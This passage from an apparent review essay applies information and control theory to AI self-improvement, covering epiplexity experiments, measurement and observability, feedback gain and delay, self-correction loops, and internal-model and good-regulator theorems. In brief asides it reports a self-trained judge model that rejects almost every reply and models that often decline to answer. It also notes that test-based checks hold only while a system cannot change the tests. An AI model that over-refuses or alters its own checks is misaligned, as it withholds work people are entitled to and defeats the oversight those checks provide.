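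This increase alone does not help a system improve. According to the second line of the theorem, the output has almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing in it to learn. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about learnable structure. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which grows very slowly. Their case that computation can create useful structure rests mostly on experiments.

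### The experiments with cellular automata

Several of these experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues compared three rules for updating a row of 64 cells. For each rule, they started from random rows, applied the rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the units in which a language model reads data.

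| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 makes each cell the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row just shifts sideways, which is easy to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and a model can gradually learn how they behave.

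In all three cases the first row and the rule determine the last row, so an observer with unlimited computing power who knew both would learn nothing from seeing it. The three programs are also nearly identical and take the same amount of computation. How much a model can learn from generated data therefore depends heavily on what the computation does.

The epiplexity figures are estimates. One method measures how far and for how long a model's prediction error stays above its final level during training. A more rigorous method tracks the gap between a student model and a teacher. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

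In another experiment with rule 54, one model had to predict the last row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. With less compute, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about the shapes and their collisions. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model had probably learned the simple rule and was just applying it. If so, the structure that the direct model learned was a set of shortcuts for an observer without enough compute to run the rule.

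This matters for a system that generates its own training data, because it may already have the program that produces the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to simulated market crises, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. But the code is useful only to a learner with enough time and computing power to run it. If a simulation takes a day, a model trained on its results might give a good approximation in a second. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar case for fast models that stand in for physics simulations. These models are less exact, but the next stage of analysis may be unable to use the details they lose.

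A model can also learn a skill that the program behind its data doesn't have. In another of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, a program produced sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model received only part of the table. The program only had to follow the table, but to predict well, the model had to infer the missing probabilities from the symbols so far, and it learned to do this. Similarly, a mystery writer can choose the culprit at the start, but the reader has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues see the same general effect in AlphaZero, whose strategies are far more elaborate than the rules it started from.

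### What more computation cannot supply

If "information" means accessible or usable information, the third premise is false, because a system can gain such information through its own computation. Computation can also increase epiplexity, but epiplexity measures all structure, including structure irrelevant to the task.

Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the reverse order. Working back from the final position was harder and produced higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned in this order were significantly better at judging which side had the advantage, but only about as good at finding the best move in chess puzzles. The structure a system learns may not help with a given task, so years of studying rule 54 might teach it a great deal without improving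 its medical advice.

Computation also does not remove the limit on learning facts about the world. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, X has no usable information about Y for any predictive family. Processing X cannot help, because the result is also independent of Y. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways for a system to remain open-ended. It can search further through the consequences of its existing evidence, or acquire new evidence through observation and experiment.

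A system may not be able to tell whether it needs more computation or new information. Suppose someone encrypts a long message by combining it with a million pseudorandom bits generated from a 256-bit key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key, and almost certainly only one would produce readable text. If the sender uses a million truly random bits instead, every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, and no amount of computation can identify the right one. Yet if the pseudorandom generator is secure, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the two encrypted texts, so an eavesdropper with limited computing power can't tell whether more computation could ever reveal the message.

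## When does control theory say that errors cannot be corrected without measurement?

According to control theory, a system needs measurement when its errors grow on their own and cannot be predicted exactly. A driver who shuts both eyes will eventually leave the road, however well they know the route, because wind and bumps keep pushing the car off course. If errors die away on their own, or if nothing unpredictable happens, a fixed plan can work. So control theory supports the second premise (that moving reliably towards a criterion takes information about where the system falls short) only when both conditions hold.

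### A plant in one equation

In control engineering, the plant is the thing to be controlled, such as a car, a boiler or a factory. The controller decides how to act on the plant, and the set point is the desired value of some feature of it, such as a speed of 100 km/h. Disturbances are influences that the controller cannot choose, such as hills and headwinds. *Overview*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, compares open-loop control to driving with closed eyes, and closed-loop control to turning the wheel according to how far the car has strayed.

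A single equation can describe a simple plant:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

Here x(k) is the error at step k, the distance from the set point, and u(k) is the controller's action. The disturbance w(k) is random, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the controller does nothing, each step multiplies the error by a. Errors shrink if a is between 0 and 1, but grow if a is above 1, which makes the plant unstable.

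Without measurement, the variance V of the error follows the rule

V(k+1) = a² V(k) + 1,

because multiplying an error by a multiplies its variance by a², and each new disturbance adds 1. Suppose a = 1.2 and the error starts at zero. The variance is 1 after one step, 2.44 after two and about 85 after ten, and it goes on growing. A controller that measures the error can set u(k) = −1.2 x(k), which cancels everything except the latest disturbance.

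| Growth factor a | Without measurement | With the error measured and cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 85 after ten steps, still growing | 1 |
| 0.8 | Settles near 2.8 | 1 |

No plan made in advance can improve the figures in the middle column, because a fixed series of actions shifts the average error without changing the variance, and random actions increase the variance. Measurement reduces the stable plant's variance from 2.8 to 1, which may or may not justify the cost of a sensor, but the unstable plant is useless without measurement.

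### When a plan is enough

If there are no disturbances, the controller can correct the error in even the unstable plant without measurement, provided it has a perfect model and knows the starting error exactly. Suppose a = 1.2 and the error starts at exactly 5. The action −6 brings the error to zero, where it stays. But if the true starting error is 5.01, the same action leaves an error of 0.012, which grows to 91 by step 50.

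Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, concludes from a similar case that stabilising an unstable plant without feedback is impossible in practice. The controller would need an exact model of the plant's dynamics and its exact starting state, and it could cancel a disturbance only by measuring it directly.

Physical machines rarely meet these conditions, but digital computation comes close. Circuits restore each voltage to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so small electrical errors don't build up. A program that multiplies 187 by 243 follows a fixed plan and gets 45,441 every time without checking anything against the world. Similarly, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) can replace a calculation with a shorter one that its designers have proved equivalent, without running the new version to check the answers. Control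 theory therefore allows improvement by calculation, as information theory does.

### Errors that leave no trace

A controller can have a sensor and still be blind to some errors. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes call a state unobservable if no record of inputs and outputs can distinguish it from zero. For example, suppose a plant has two errors, but the sensor y shows only one of them:

x₁(k+1) = 0.8 x₁(k) + u₁(k)

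x₂(k+1) = 1.2 x₂(k) + u₂(k)

y(k) = x₁(k).

The controller can act on x₂ but can't measure it. Suppose two cases are identical except that x₂ starts at +1 in one and −1 in the other. The measurements are the same in both, so any controller must take the same actions in both. The gap between the two values of x₂ therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. It starts at 2 and reaches about 77 after twenty steps, so by then the error in at least one case must be larger than 38.

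The sensor doesn't have to measure an error directly. If the first equation also contained the term 0.1 x₂(k), the hidden error would affect the visible one, and the controller could work out x₂ by comparing two successive readings of x₁. A hidden error may also be harmless. If its growth factor were 0.8, it would fade by itself. Peet's *Observability* shows how to split any linear system into a part that the measurements reveal and a part that never affects them. Engineers call the system detectable if the hidden part is stable.

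According to Friedland, Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in the 1950s to explain a failure that other methods missed. Engineers had tried to stabilise plants by adding a component to cancel the unstable behaviour. Even when the cancellation was perfect, the instability could remain inside the system while the output looked normal.

A language model can have a similar problem if it looks for mistakes by answering a question several times and comparing the answers. A slip in arithmetic will probably appear in only some of the answers. But if the model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it may give the same wrong dose every time, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

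### How many bits does control need?

Control theory can also say how much measurement is enough. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure a controller's success by how far it reduces the entropy of the plant, or the uncertainty about its state. They prove that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the reduction with feedback, ΔH_open is the best reduction without it, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller C gathers about the plant's state X. Each bit of measurement can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

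In their simplest example, the plant is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can leave the bit alone or flip it. If it acts without measuring the bit, the result is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it measures the bit first and flips it only if it is 1, the result is always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the reading carries 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty.

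If the controller also has a third action that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, it can remove all the uncertainty about the bit without measuring it, and ΔH_open rises from 0 to 1. A stable plant similarly brings many different starting errors close to the same value.

In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd give a second proof, which treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each possible measurement reading. A reading reduces the average uncertainty by I(X;C), and the action that follows can then remove no more uncertainty than an open-loop action could. They specify that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction from any starting distribution, because an action that barely reduces the original uncertainty may reduce the remaining uncertainty more after a measurement.

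However, low entropy does not mean success. A controller that always leaves the bit at 1 removes all uncertainty about the bit's value, but that value is always wrong if the set point is 0. Similarly, the judge model that Li, Sun and Deng trained on its own verdicts became highly predictable by rejecting almost every reply.

The bound also covers only one round of measurement and action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes. Under the data-rate theorem, a controller that acts repeatedly needs measurements that remove uncertainty at least as fast as the plant creates it. In the unstable plant above, each step stretches the range of possible errors by a factor of 1.2, which adds log₂ 1.2 = 0.263 bits of uncertainty.

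A plant with several variables has several growth factors, known as eigenvalues. To stabilise a linear plant over a noiseless channel, the controller needs a data rate R, in bits per step, of

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues, those with a size greater than 1. A plant with growth factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8 needs more than 0.263 + 0.585 = 0.848 bits per step. The stable factor adds nothing. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes versions of the theorem for noisy plants, and *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends it to noisy channels, where each unstable eigenvalue requires its own reliable stream of messages.

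At a rate below one bit per step, the controller doesn't receive a message at every step. One bit can halve the range of possible errors. If a = 1.2, the range grows by a factor of 1.73 in three steps, so one bit every three steps is enough. In four steps it grows by a factor of 2.07, so one bit every four steps is too little. Five bits every 19 steps is just enough, because the range grows by a factor of 31.9 in that time and five bits can divide it into 32 parts.

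*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a controller that receives a message of fixed size at every step. One bit is enough if the growth factor a is at least 1 and less than 2. Suppose a = 1.2, every disturbance lies between −1 and 1, and the controller knows that the error is between −2.5 and 2.5. The message tells it only whether the error is positive or negative. If the error is positive, the plant multiplies it by 1.2, which puts it between 0 and 3. The controller subtracts 1.5, which brings it to between −1.5 and 1.5, and after the next disturbance it is between −2.5 and 2.5 again. The controller can repeat this forever without learning the size of the error.

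Many real disturbances have no upper limit, and a single large one would make this method fail. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor use some of its messages to report whether the error is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error again.

The amount of feedback can therefore be tiny compared with the plant's complexity, but the feedback has to be about the errors that grow. In the two-variable example, a million bits about x₁ would not help correct errors in x₂.

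### How feedback can make errors worse

Feedback can also make a stable plant unstable. If the controller sets u(k) = −g x(k), where the gain g is the strength of the correction, each error is multiplied by a − g in the next step. The errors shrink only if a − g is between −1 and 1. For the unstable plant with a = 1.2, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 works. But for the stable plant with a = 0.8, a gain of 2 multiplies each error by −1.2. The error changes sign at every step and grows, and the variance again reaches about 85 after ten steps.

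A controller should make smaller corrections when its sensor is noisy. Suppose the plant's error has a variance of 1 and the sensor's error has a variance of 4. If the controller subtracts the full reading, it replaces the plant's error with the sensor's, and the variance rises from 1 to 4. Touchette and Lloyd show that the best gain, meaning the fraction of the reading to subtract, is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the plant's error and N that of the sensor's. Here that gain is 0.2, which reduces the variance to 0.8. Similarly, a model that rewrites its answer every time an unreliable critic objects is using too high a gain.

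Delay also lowers the highest safe gain. If the controller of the a = 1.2 plant receives each error measurement one step late, the safe range of gains shrinks from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1. The gain of 1.2, which was ideal without the delay, now makes the error swing back and forth by growing amounts.

A controller can compensate for some of this with an internal model, which predicts the current error by adding the effect of the controller's latest action to the old reading. In this example, prediction gives a variance of 2.44, compared with about 3.6 for the best fixed gain without it. Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception–action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* that signals from motor areas of the brain back towards sensory areas serve this purpose. In their model of a hand tracking a moving object, the delayed loop fails without such signals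 once the growth factor reaches about 2. The internal model does not replace feedback, because its prediction still starts from an outside measurement.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applies the theory of delay to groups of language models that exchange claims while a verifier checks them. By the time a correction arrives, the models may have moved on. In the simplest version, errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves, and each correction removes a fraction α of the error from ℓ rounds earlier:

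e(t+1) = e(t) − α e(t−ℓ).

The errors die away only if α is below 2 sin(π/(4ℓ + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

With a gain of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, an error that starts at 1 falls to zero in two rounds. But the corrections are still based on the original error, so they continue, and after six rounds the error is −2.

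Itkin tested this rule on six language models with eight numerical questions. A program that knew the right answers calculated each correction, and Itkin instructed the models to follow it along with their peers' estimates. With a gain of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the group's estimate went both clearly above and clearly below the right answer in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. With no delay, this happened in 0% to 4% of runs.

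These results mainly confirm that language models can carry out a rule they are given, but don't establish that ordinary fact-checking follows the same rule. In a second study, which was closer to real use, a group of models discussed 400 factual questions while another copy of the same model checked their answers against reference material. Itkin could not determine whether delay made the errors fluctuate more or less, largely because the models often declined to answer.

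The same danger could arise in training. Suppose a developer corrects each new version of a model using complaints about a version from five releases ago. If the old version was too cautious, the developer may keep making the model less cautious after it has already become reckless.

### Self-correction as a control loop

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, argues that only a closed-loop AI can improve itself, because an open-loop one can carry out a plan but cannot change it in response to the results. A comment under the post adds that a language model that reads its own earlier output is not a closed-loop controller unless something also evaluates that output against an objective.

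Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) try to build such a loop in *CyberCorrect* for a model that corrects its own answers. The language model is the plant and an error-free answer is the set point. The sensor combines three measures: agreement among five attempts at the question, the model's stated confidence in each step, and the model's own assessment of whether each step follows from the one before. The controller then writes a specific instruction, such as to redo the arithmetic in step 2. The loop runs for at most three rounds and reverts to the previous answer if the estimated error has risen.

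On 440 reasoning tasks, this method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method. GPT-4 received no external feedback on whether its answers were correct, so the result is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that no correction is possible without such feedback.

Part of the gain may be specific to the test. Wu and colleagues built most of the tasks around three types of error, and their controller has one instruction for each type. They also tested four error-detection thresholds on the same tasks, and the one they used scored best. On two public benchmarks, the gains were 7.8 and 8.8 percentage points. Majority voting among five attempts, with no correction loop, raised accuracy on their own tasks to 67.5%.

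The comparison with control theory is also weaker than it looks, because the sensor doesn't measure the distance from the set point. It consists of the model's own judgements, whereas a thermometer responds to the room's temperature regardless of any assumptions built into the controller. Wu and colleagues count the loop as having converged when the estimated error stops changing, so a model that settles confidently on a wrong answer counts as a success by that measure. Their "overshoot rate" also depends on the estimated error, not the true one.

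If the sensor cannot detect errors that the model makes consistently, some types of mistake should be harder to correct than others. The loop corrected 78.3% of arithmetic errors, 65.0% of gaps in logic and only 54.2% of false premises. This pattern is consistent with observability, although Wu and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of re-examining basic assumptions.

Forecasting presents the same problem in a form that is easier to analyse. A language model that predicts electricity demand hour by hour uses each prediction as input for the next, so an early mistake can grow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, add a small network that estimates the current error and corrects for it, since the true error is unavailable when the model makes its forecast. Under their assumptions, the size of the error eventually stays within

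(γ + η)/(1 − q),

where γ limits the new error at each step, η limits the mistake in the estimate, and q is the fraction of the old error that survives correction. If γ = 1 and q = 0.2, a perfect estimate keeps the error within 1.25. An estimate that can be off by 0.5 raises the limit to 1.875.

An estimator like this can learn from past data that the model tends to underpredict demand on cold mornings, but it can't detect an unexpected power cut that hasn't affected its inputs. Self-correction therefore works best on errors that follow a pattern or vary between attempts, and worst on errors caused by a new event or a false belief that the model holds consistently.

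### What is the set point of a learning system?

CyberCorrect changes an answer but not the model's weights, so by itself it is not self-improvement. To apply control theory to a model that changes its own weights, we have to decide which parts of the training process correspond to which parts of a control system. The weights could be the state, and the training procedure could be the plant that turns one set of weights into the next. The choice of training data would be the action, test scores would be the measurements, and random variation in the data would be a disturbance.

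The theorems then depend on facts that cannot be inferred from this description, most importantly whether errors grow from one round of training to the next. Some errors may grow while others shrink, and only experiments can show which. The simple form of the data-rate theorem also assumes linear plants, and neural networks are not linear. *Invariance Properties* explains that, for nonlinear systems, staying close to a point, staying inside a region and recovering from any starting state are fundamentally different problems.

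Stability is also not the same as being right. In the earlier example of a model that retrains on its own records of coin flips, each round reverses 5% of the records at random. If p is the share of wrong records, then

p(k+1) = 0.9 p(k) + 0.05.

The growth factor is 0.9, so the process is stable, but it settles at p = 0.5, where the records are no better than guesses. A stable process reaches its resting point without feedback, but keeping it anywhere else may require a lot of feedback.

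Measurement can also come from inside the AI system. Control theory requires information about the plant, which may be part of the same machine as the controller. For example, a program that rewrites its own code can time each new version with the computer's clock.

The set point is the hardest part of a control loop to apply to self-improvement. *Overview* defines regulation as making a plant follow a command while resisting disturbances, so someone has to supply the command. A thermostat has a target of 20 degrees and can calculate how far the room is from it. A program that rewrites itself to run faster has no such target if nobody knows how fast the best possible version would be.

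The program can still make progress by comparing versions. If version B finishes sooner than version A, the program can keep B without knowing how far either is from the ideal. Engineers use a related method, extremum-seeking control, when they don't know the best setting for a machine. The controller varies the setting slightly, measures whether performance rises or falls, and moves the setting in the direction that improves performance. This is still feedback, but the controller compares measurements with each other instead of with a known target.

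Regulation better describes the narrower task of preserving what a system can already do while it changes. A developer can set a minimum score for each existing skill, test every new version and reject any that falls below a minimum. These scores are known set points, and the errors are measurable, at least as long as the system can't change the tests.

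## Does a good enough internal model remove the need for feedback?

A system with a good internal model needs less feedback, but the model can replace feedback only if it is exact and stays exact. The main theorem on the subject is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s. Under this principle, a controller that cancels a disturbance completely, and keeps doing so when the system it controls changes slightly, must measure its error and contain a model of whatever generates the disturbance.

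### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Suppose x is how far a room is above its target temperature, u is the action of a heating and cooling unit, and d is the warming effect of the sun. If x′ is the rate at which x changes, a simple plant is

x′ = −x + u + d.

The term −x means that the room drifts back to its target when nothing disturbs it. If d = 1 and the unit does nothing, the room settles 1 degree too warm.

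A proportional controller acts in proportion to the error, so u = −Kx, where K is the gain. The room settles when x′ = 0, which gives

x = 1/(1 + K).

With K = 9, the room stays 0.1 degrees too warm. A higher gain shrinks the error but never removes it, because at zero error this controller would do nothing and the sun would warm the room again.

An integrator solves the problem by keeping a running total z of the error, so that z′ = x. The controller then uses both the current error and the total:

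u = −9x − z.

The total stops changing only when x = 0. By then z has reached 1, so the unit provides exactly the cooling needed to offset the sun. Engineers use this device as the "I" in PID control, a standard method that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*).

The integrator models the disturbance in a narrow sense. A constant disturbance satisfies d′ = 0, and once the error is zero, the integrator satisfies the same equation, z′ = 0. The model includes the fact that the disturbance is constant but not its size, which the controller gets from feedback.

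If the designer knew the size of the disturbance in advance, the controller could set u = −1 and work without a thermometer. But suppose the cooling unit is slightly worn and delivers only 90% of the commanded cooling. The fixed plan then leaves the room 0.1 degrees too warm. With the integrator, z rises to 1.11 instead of 1, and the error still goes to zero.

### Cancelling a regular cycle

An integrator does not work for every disturbance. If the sun's effect rises and falls as d = sin t, the controller above leaves an error that swings between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as with no integrator. To cancel this disturbance, the controller needs an oscillator:

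v″ = −v + 10x′

u = −9x − v,

where v″ is the rate at which v′ changes. When the error is zero, the first equation becomes v″ = −v, which is the rule that sin t follows. The oscillator can cancel any wave of this frequency, whatever its height and timing, because feedback adjusts v to match.

The next table shows what happens when the disturbance differs from the one the oscillator models. Without the oscillator, the largest error would be about 0.10 in every row.

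| Disturbance | Largest error once the system settles |
|---|---|
| sin t | 0 |
| sin 1.01t | 0.002 |
| sin 1.1t | 0.02 |
| sin 2t | 0.09 |
| Constant, d = 1 | 0.10 |

A slightly wrong model is still very useful, but it hardly helps when the frequency is twice what was expected. The feedback keeps the error to 0.10 or less in every case.

A controller with the same model but no feedback does far worse. Suppose it outputs −sin t while the true disturbance is sin 1.01t. The two nearly cancel at first but drift out of phase, and after about 314 units of time the controller pushes the temperature in the same direction as the sun does. The room then swings twice as far from its target as it would with no controller. With feedback, the same 1% mistake causes a temperature error of only 0.002 degrees.

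### What the theorem proves

Francis and Wonham set out the general result in two papers, *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). Wonham later summarised it as two assertions:

- If a controller uses error feedback and achieves perfect regulation, it contains an internal model.
- If perfect regulation survives small changes in the system, the controller uses error feedback and contains an internal model.

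"Perfect regulation" means that the error goes to zero, and the internal model is a copy of the rule that generates the disturbance or the target. A controller with several errors to remove may need several copies. The second assertion bears directly on whether a model can replace feedback, because feedback is part of its conclusion. The fixed plan u = −1 achieves perfect regulation without feedback, but only until the cooling unit wears.

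The converse also holds for these systems. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, explain that if the loop is stable and has both feedback and the right model, changes in the plant do not spoil the regulation. They add that the task depends on what the designer knows about the disturbance. Regulation would be much simpler if the controller could measure the disturbance directly, but they consider this unrealistic. If nothing is known about the disturbance, the controller can at best keep the error within some limit. The internal model principle covers the middle case, in which the disturbance belongs to a known family, such as all sine waves of one frequency.

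The theorem is about removing the error completely. The proportional controller has no model of the sun and leaves the room 0.1 degrees too warm, which most people would be happy with. So the theorem does not show that every useful controller needs a model.

### The principle in sets and functions

Wonham also proved a version that uses no differential equations. Let X be the set of all joint states of the controller and its environment. A function α gives the next joint state, and a function γ picks out the controller's part of a joint state. G is the set of good states, in which the error is zero, and A is the set of states in which the whole system ends up. The theorem has three main conditions:

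- **Regulation:** every state in A is also in G.
- **Feedback:** within G, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. If γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).
- **Observability:** two different states in A never produce the same endless sequence of controller states.

It follows that the controller has its own rule β for moving from state to state, with

β(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in G,

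and that each state in A has a different controller state. Anyone who knows the controller's state can therefore work out the environment's state, now and at every later step. The proof is short. If two states in A shared a controller state, the feedback condition would make their next controller states equal too, and so on for ever, which observability rules out.

Despite its name, the feedback condition means that the controller runs by itself. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation posted on LessWrong, explains that this is because the controller's only input is the error signal, which is zero in a good state. The controller is still receiving feedback in that state, because a reading of zero shows that nothing has gone wrong, which a disconnected sensor could not show.

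For example, suppose a camera follows a toy train round a track with three stations, and the train moves on one station at every step. If the camera is pointing at the train, there is no error and the camera turns to the next station. Otherwise, an error signal holds the camera still until the train arrives. From then on, the camera always points at the train, and the camera's position is a model of the train's.

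Suppose the train starts to run backwards. The camera's model is now wrong, but the error signal keeps stopping the camera, so it still points at the train on half of the steps. If someone also disconnects the error signal, so that the camera always turns, it points at the train on one step in three, which is as often as a camera fixed on one station would.

### Is it really a model?

A commenter on the LessWrong explanation objected that the abstract theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The explanation's author largely agreed, and added that the interesting part is Wonham's claim that working controllers meet the theorem's conditions.

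A follow-up post, *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, gives an example of how weak this kind of model can be. Two accurate clocks in different towns always show the same time, so each counts as a model of the other. But if someone moves the hands of one clock, the other does not change. According to the post, a controller that runs by itself under a fixed rule also cannot match an environment that contains randomness.

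*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the definition is far too permissive because it covers systems that do not use a model. One of Thobani's examples, as retold in the follow-up post, is a radioactive rock on a beach, which can count as a model of the waves. Thobani holds that a real model has to make predictions that represent things in the world and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

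These objections weaken the claim that good controllers must contain a model in the everyday sense, but not the case for feedback. The clocks show that a model can stay accurate for years with no connection to its subject and then become wrong without any sign of the error.

### The good regulator theorem

A better-known result comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event S and the response R together determine an outcome Z. They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum follows a function h from S to R, so it always responds to the same event in the same way.

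The proof is by contradiction. If a best regulator sometimes responded to one event in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would reduce the entropy, so the regulator would not be the best. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without increasing the entropy.

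The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to the simplest of the best regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge, and it counts a fixed set of responses as a model, which is a strange use of the word. A controller that always sets a bit to 0 meets this definition, though it contains no information about the bit.

Conant and Ashby write that a regulator must receive information about the disturbance by some route, so it still needs measurement. It can respond to an error, as a cow's brain does when blood temperature falls, or it can detect the cause, as when the cow's skin senses cold air and the body produces heat before the blood cools. They also note that if the system's statistics change, the model has to change with them.

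They consider error control inferior because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. The integrator removes the error completely when the disturbance is constant, because the disturbance brings no new uncertainty once the controller has found its size. But when the disturbance changes unpredictably at every step, a regulator can respond to each error only after it has happened.

In a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding an information bottleneck. The regulator receives some data X about the system S and has to compress them into a memory M. Later it receives a new input that specifies its task, and it must choose an action using only M and that input. If the tasks are varied enough that every difference in what X reveals about S matters for at least one of them, M has to contain the full probability distribution P(S|X).

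For example, suppose a doctor examines a patient and leaves a note for a colleague. If the colleague will only ask whether to operate, a "yes" or "no" is enough, but if the colleague might ask anything, the note has to contain everything relevant the examination revealed.

This is much closer to what people mean by a model. But M comes from X, so by the data-processing inequality M cannot contain more information about S than X does. In Wentworth's version, the model is a record of past observations, and its quality depends on them.

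*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, a doorstop is a good regulator that can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one.

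### What competent agents must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The paper proves that one can recover such a model from the choices of any agent that is competent at a varied enough set of long-term goals, however its developers built or trained it.

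The proof relies on how an agent chooses between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. Someone asks it to push the door 100 times and either open it at most k times or open it more than k times. The robot has to commit to one of these goals with its first action. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around k = 70. An observer can therefore work out the probability from the robot's choices alone.

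If P is the true probability and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. An agent that can handle longer plans must have a more accurate model. For example, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value if n = 101, and within 0.0075 if n = 10,001.

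Richens and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. With more experience of the environment, the agent could handle longer goals and the recovered model became more accurate. The recovery worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem covers only fully observable environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of each action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no world model.

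The result describes the model inside a competent agent, but not how it got there. Suppose the door's probability was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An estimate that is always within 0.075 of the truth carries at least 2.7 bits about it. The data-processing inequality implies that the agent cannot have produced those bits by thinking, so they must have come from outside, possibly long ago in its training data.

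Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model of an environment is enough to find a good strategy for any well-defined objective, without further interaction with that environment. So an AI that has learned the rules of an unchanging world could keep improving at new tasks by planning alone.

The agents in the theorem need to learn less from experience, but they still observe the state of the world before each action. Many real environments are also too complex or unpredictable to model well in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that in these, "some amount of online learning will be necessary", at a pace limited by how fast the agent can interact with the world.

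### When the world leaves the model's range

The internal model principle applies to self-training AI only by analogy. Francis and Wonham's proof covers linear plants and controllers with fixed rules, and nobody has shown that training a language model meets its conditions. Wonham writes that questions of adaptation and learning remain open. The conclusion about the robot's 2.7 bits is better supported, because it follows from Richens and colleagues' theorem and the data-processing inequality.

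The analogy still helps show what could go wrong. Suppose a language model has learned how a software library behaves, and it practises by writing programs and predicting what they would do. Then a new version of the library swaps the order of two inputs to a function.

If the model already treats the order as uncertain, one failed run may be enough to show which order is right, much as feedback supplies the oscillator with the height and timing of a wave. If the model treats the old order as fixed, the change is outside what the model covers. Real test results would still show that something was wrong, but finding the cause might take many more of them. Without real results, the AI would keep practising the old order and its model would keep predicting success.

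Wonham quotes the river pilot who taught Mark Twain that "you can always steer by the shape that's in your head". This works while the river keeps its shape, but not after a flood has moved a sandbank. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore includes a way to update on new observations in its definition of a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that an agent's own experience makes its model more accurate in the situations that matter most for its decisions.

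### When the model supplies its own error signal
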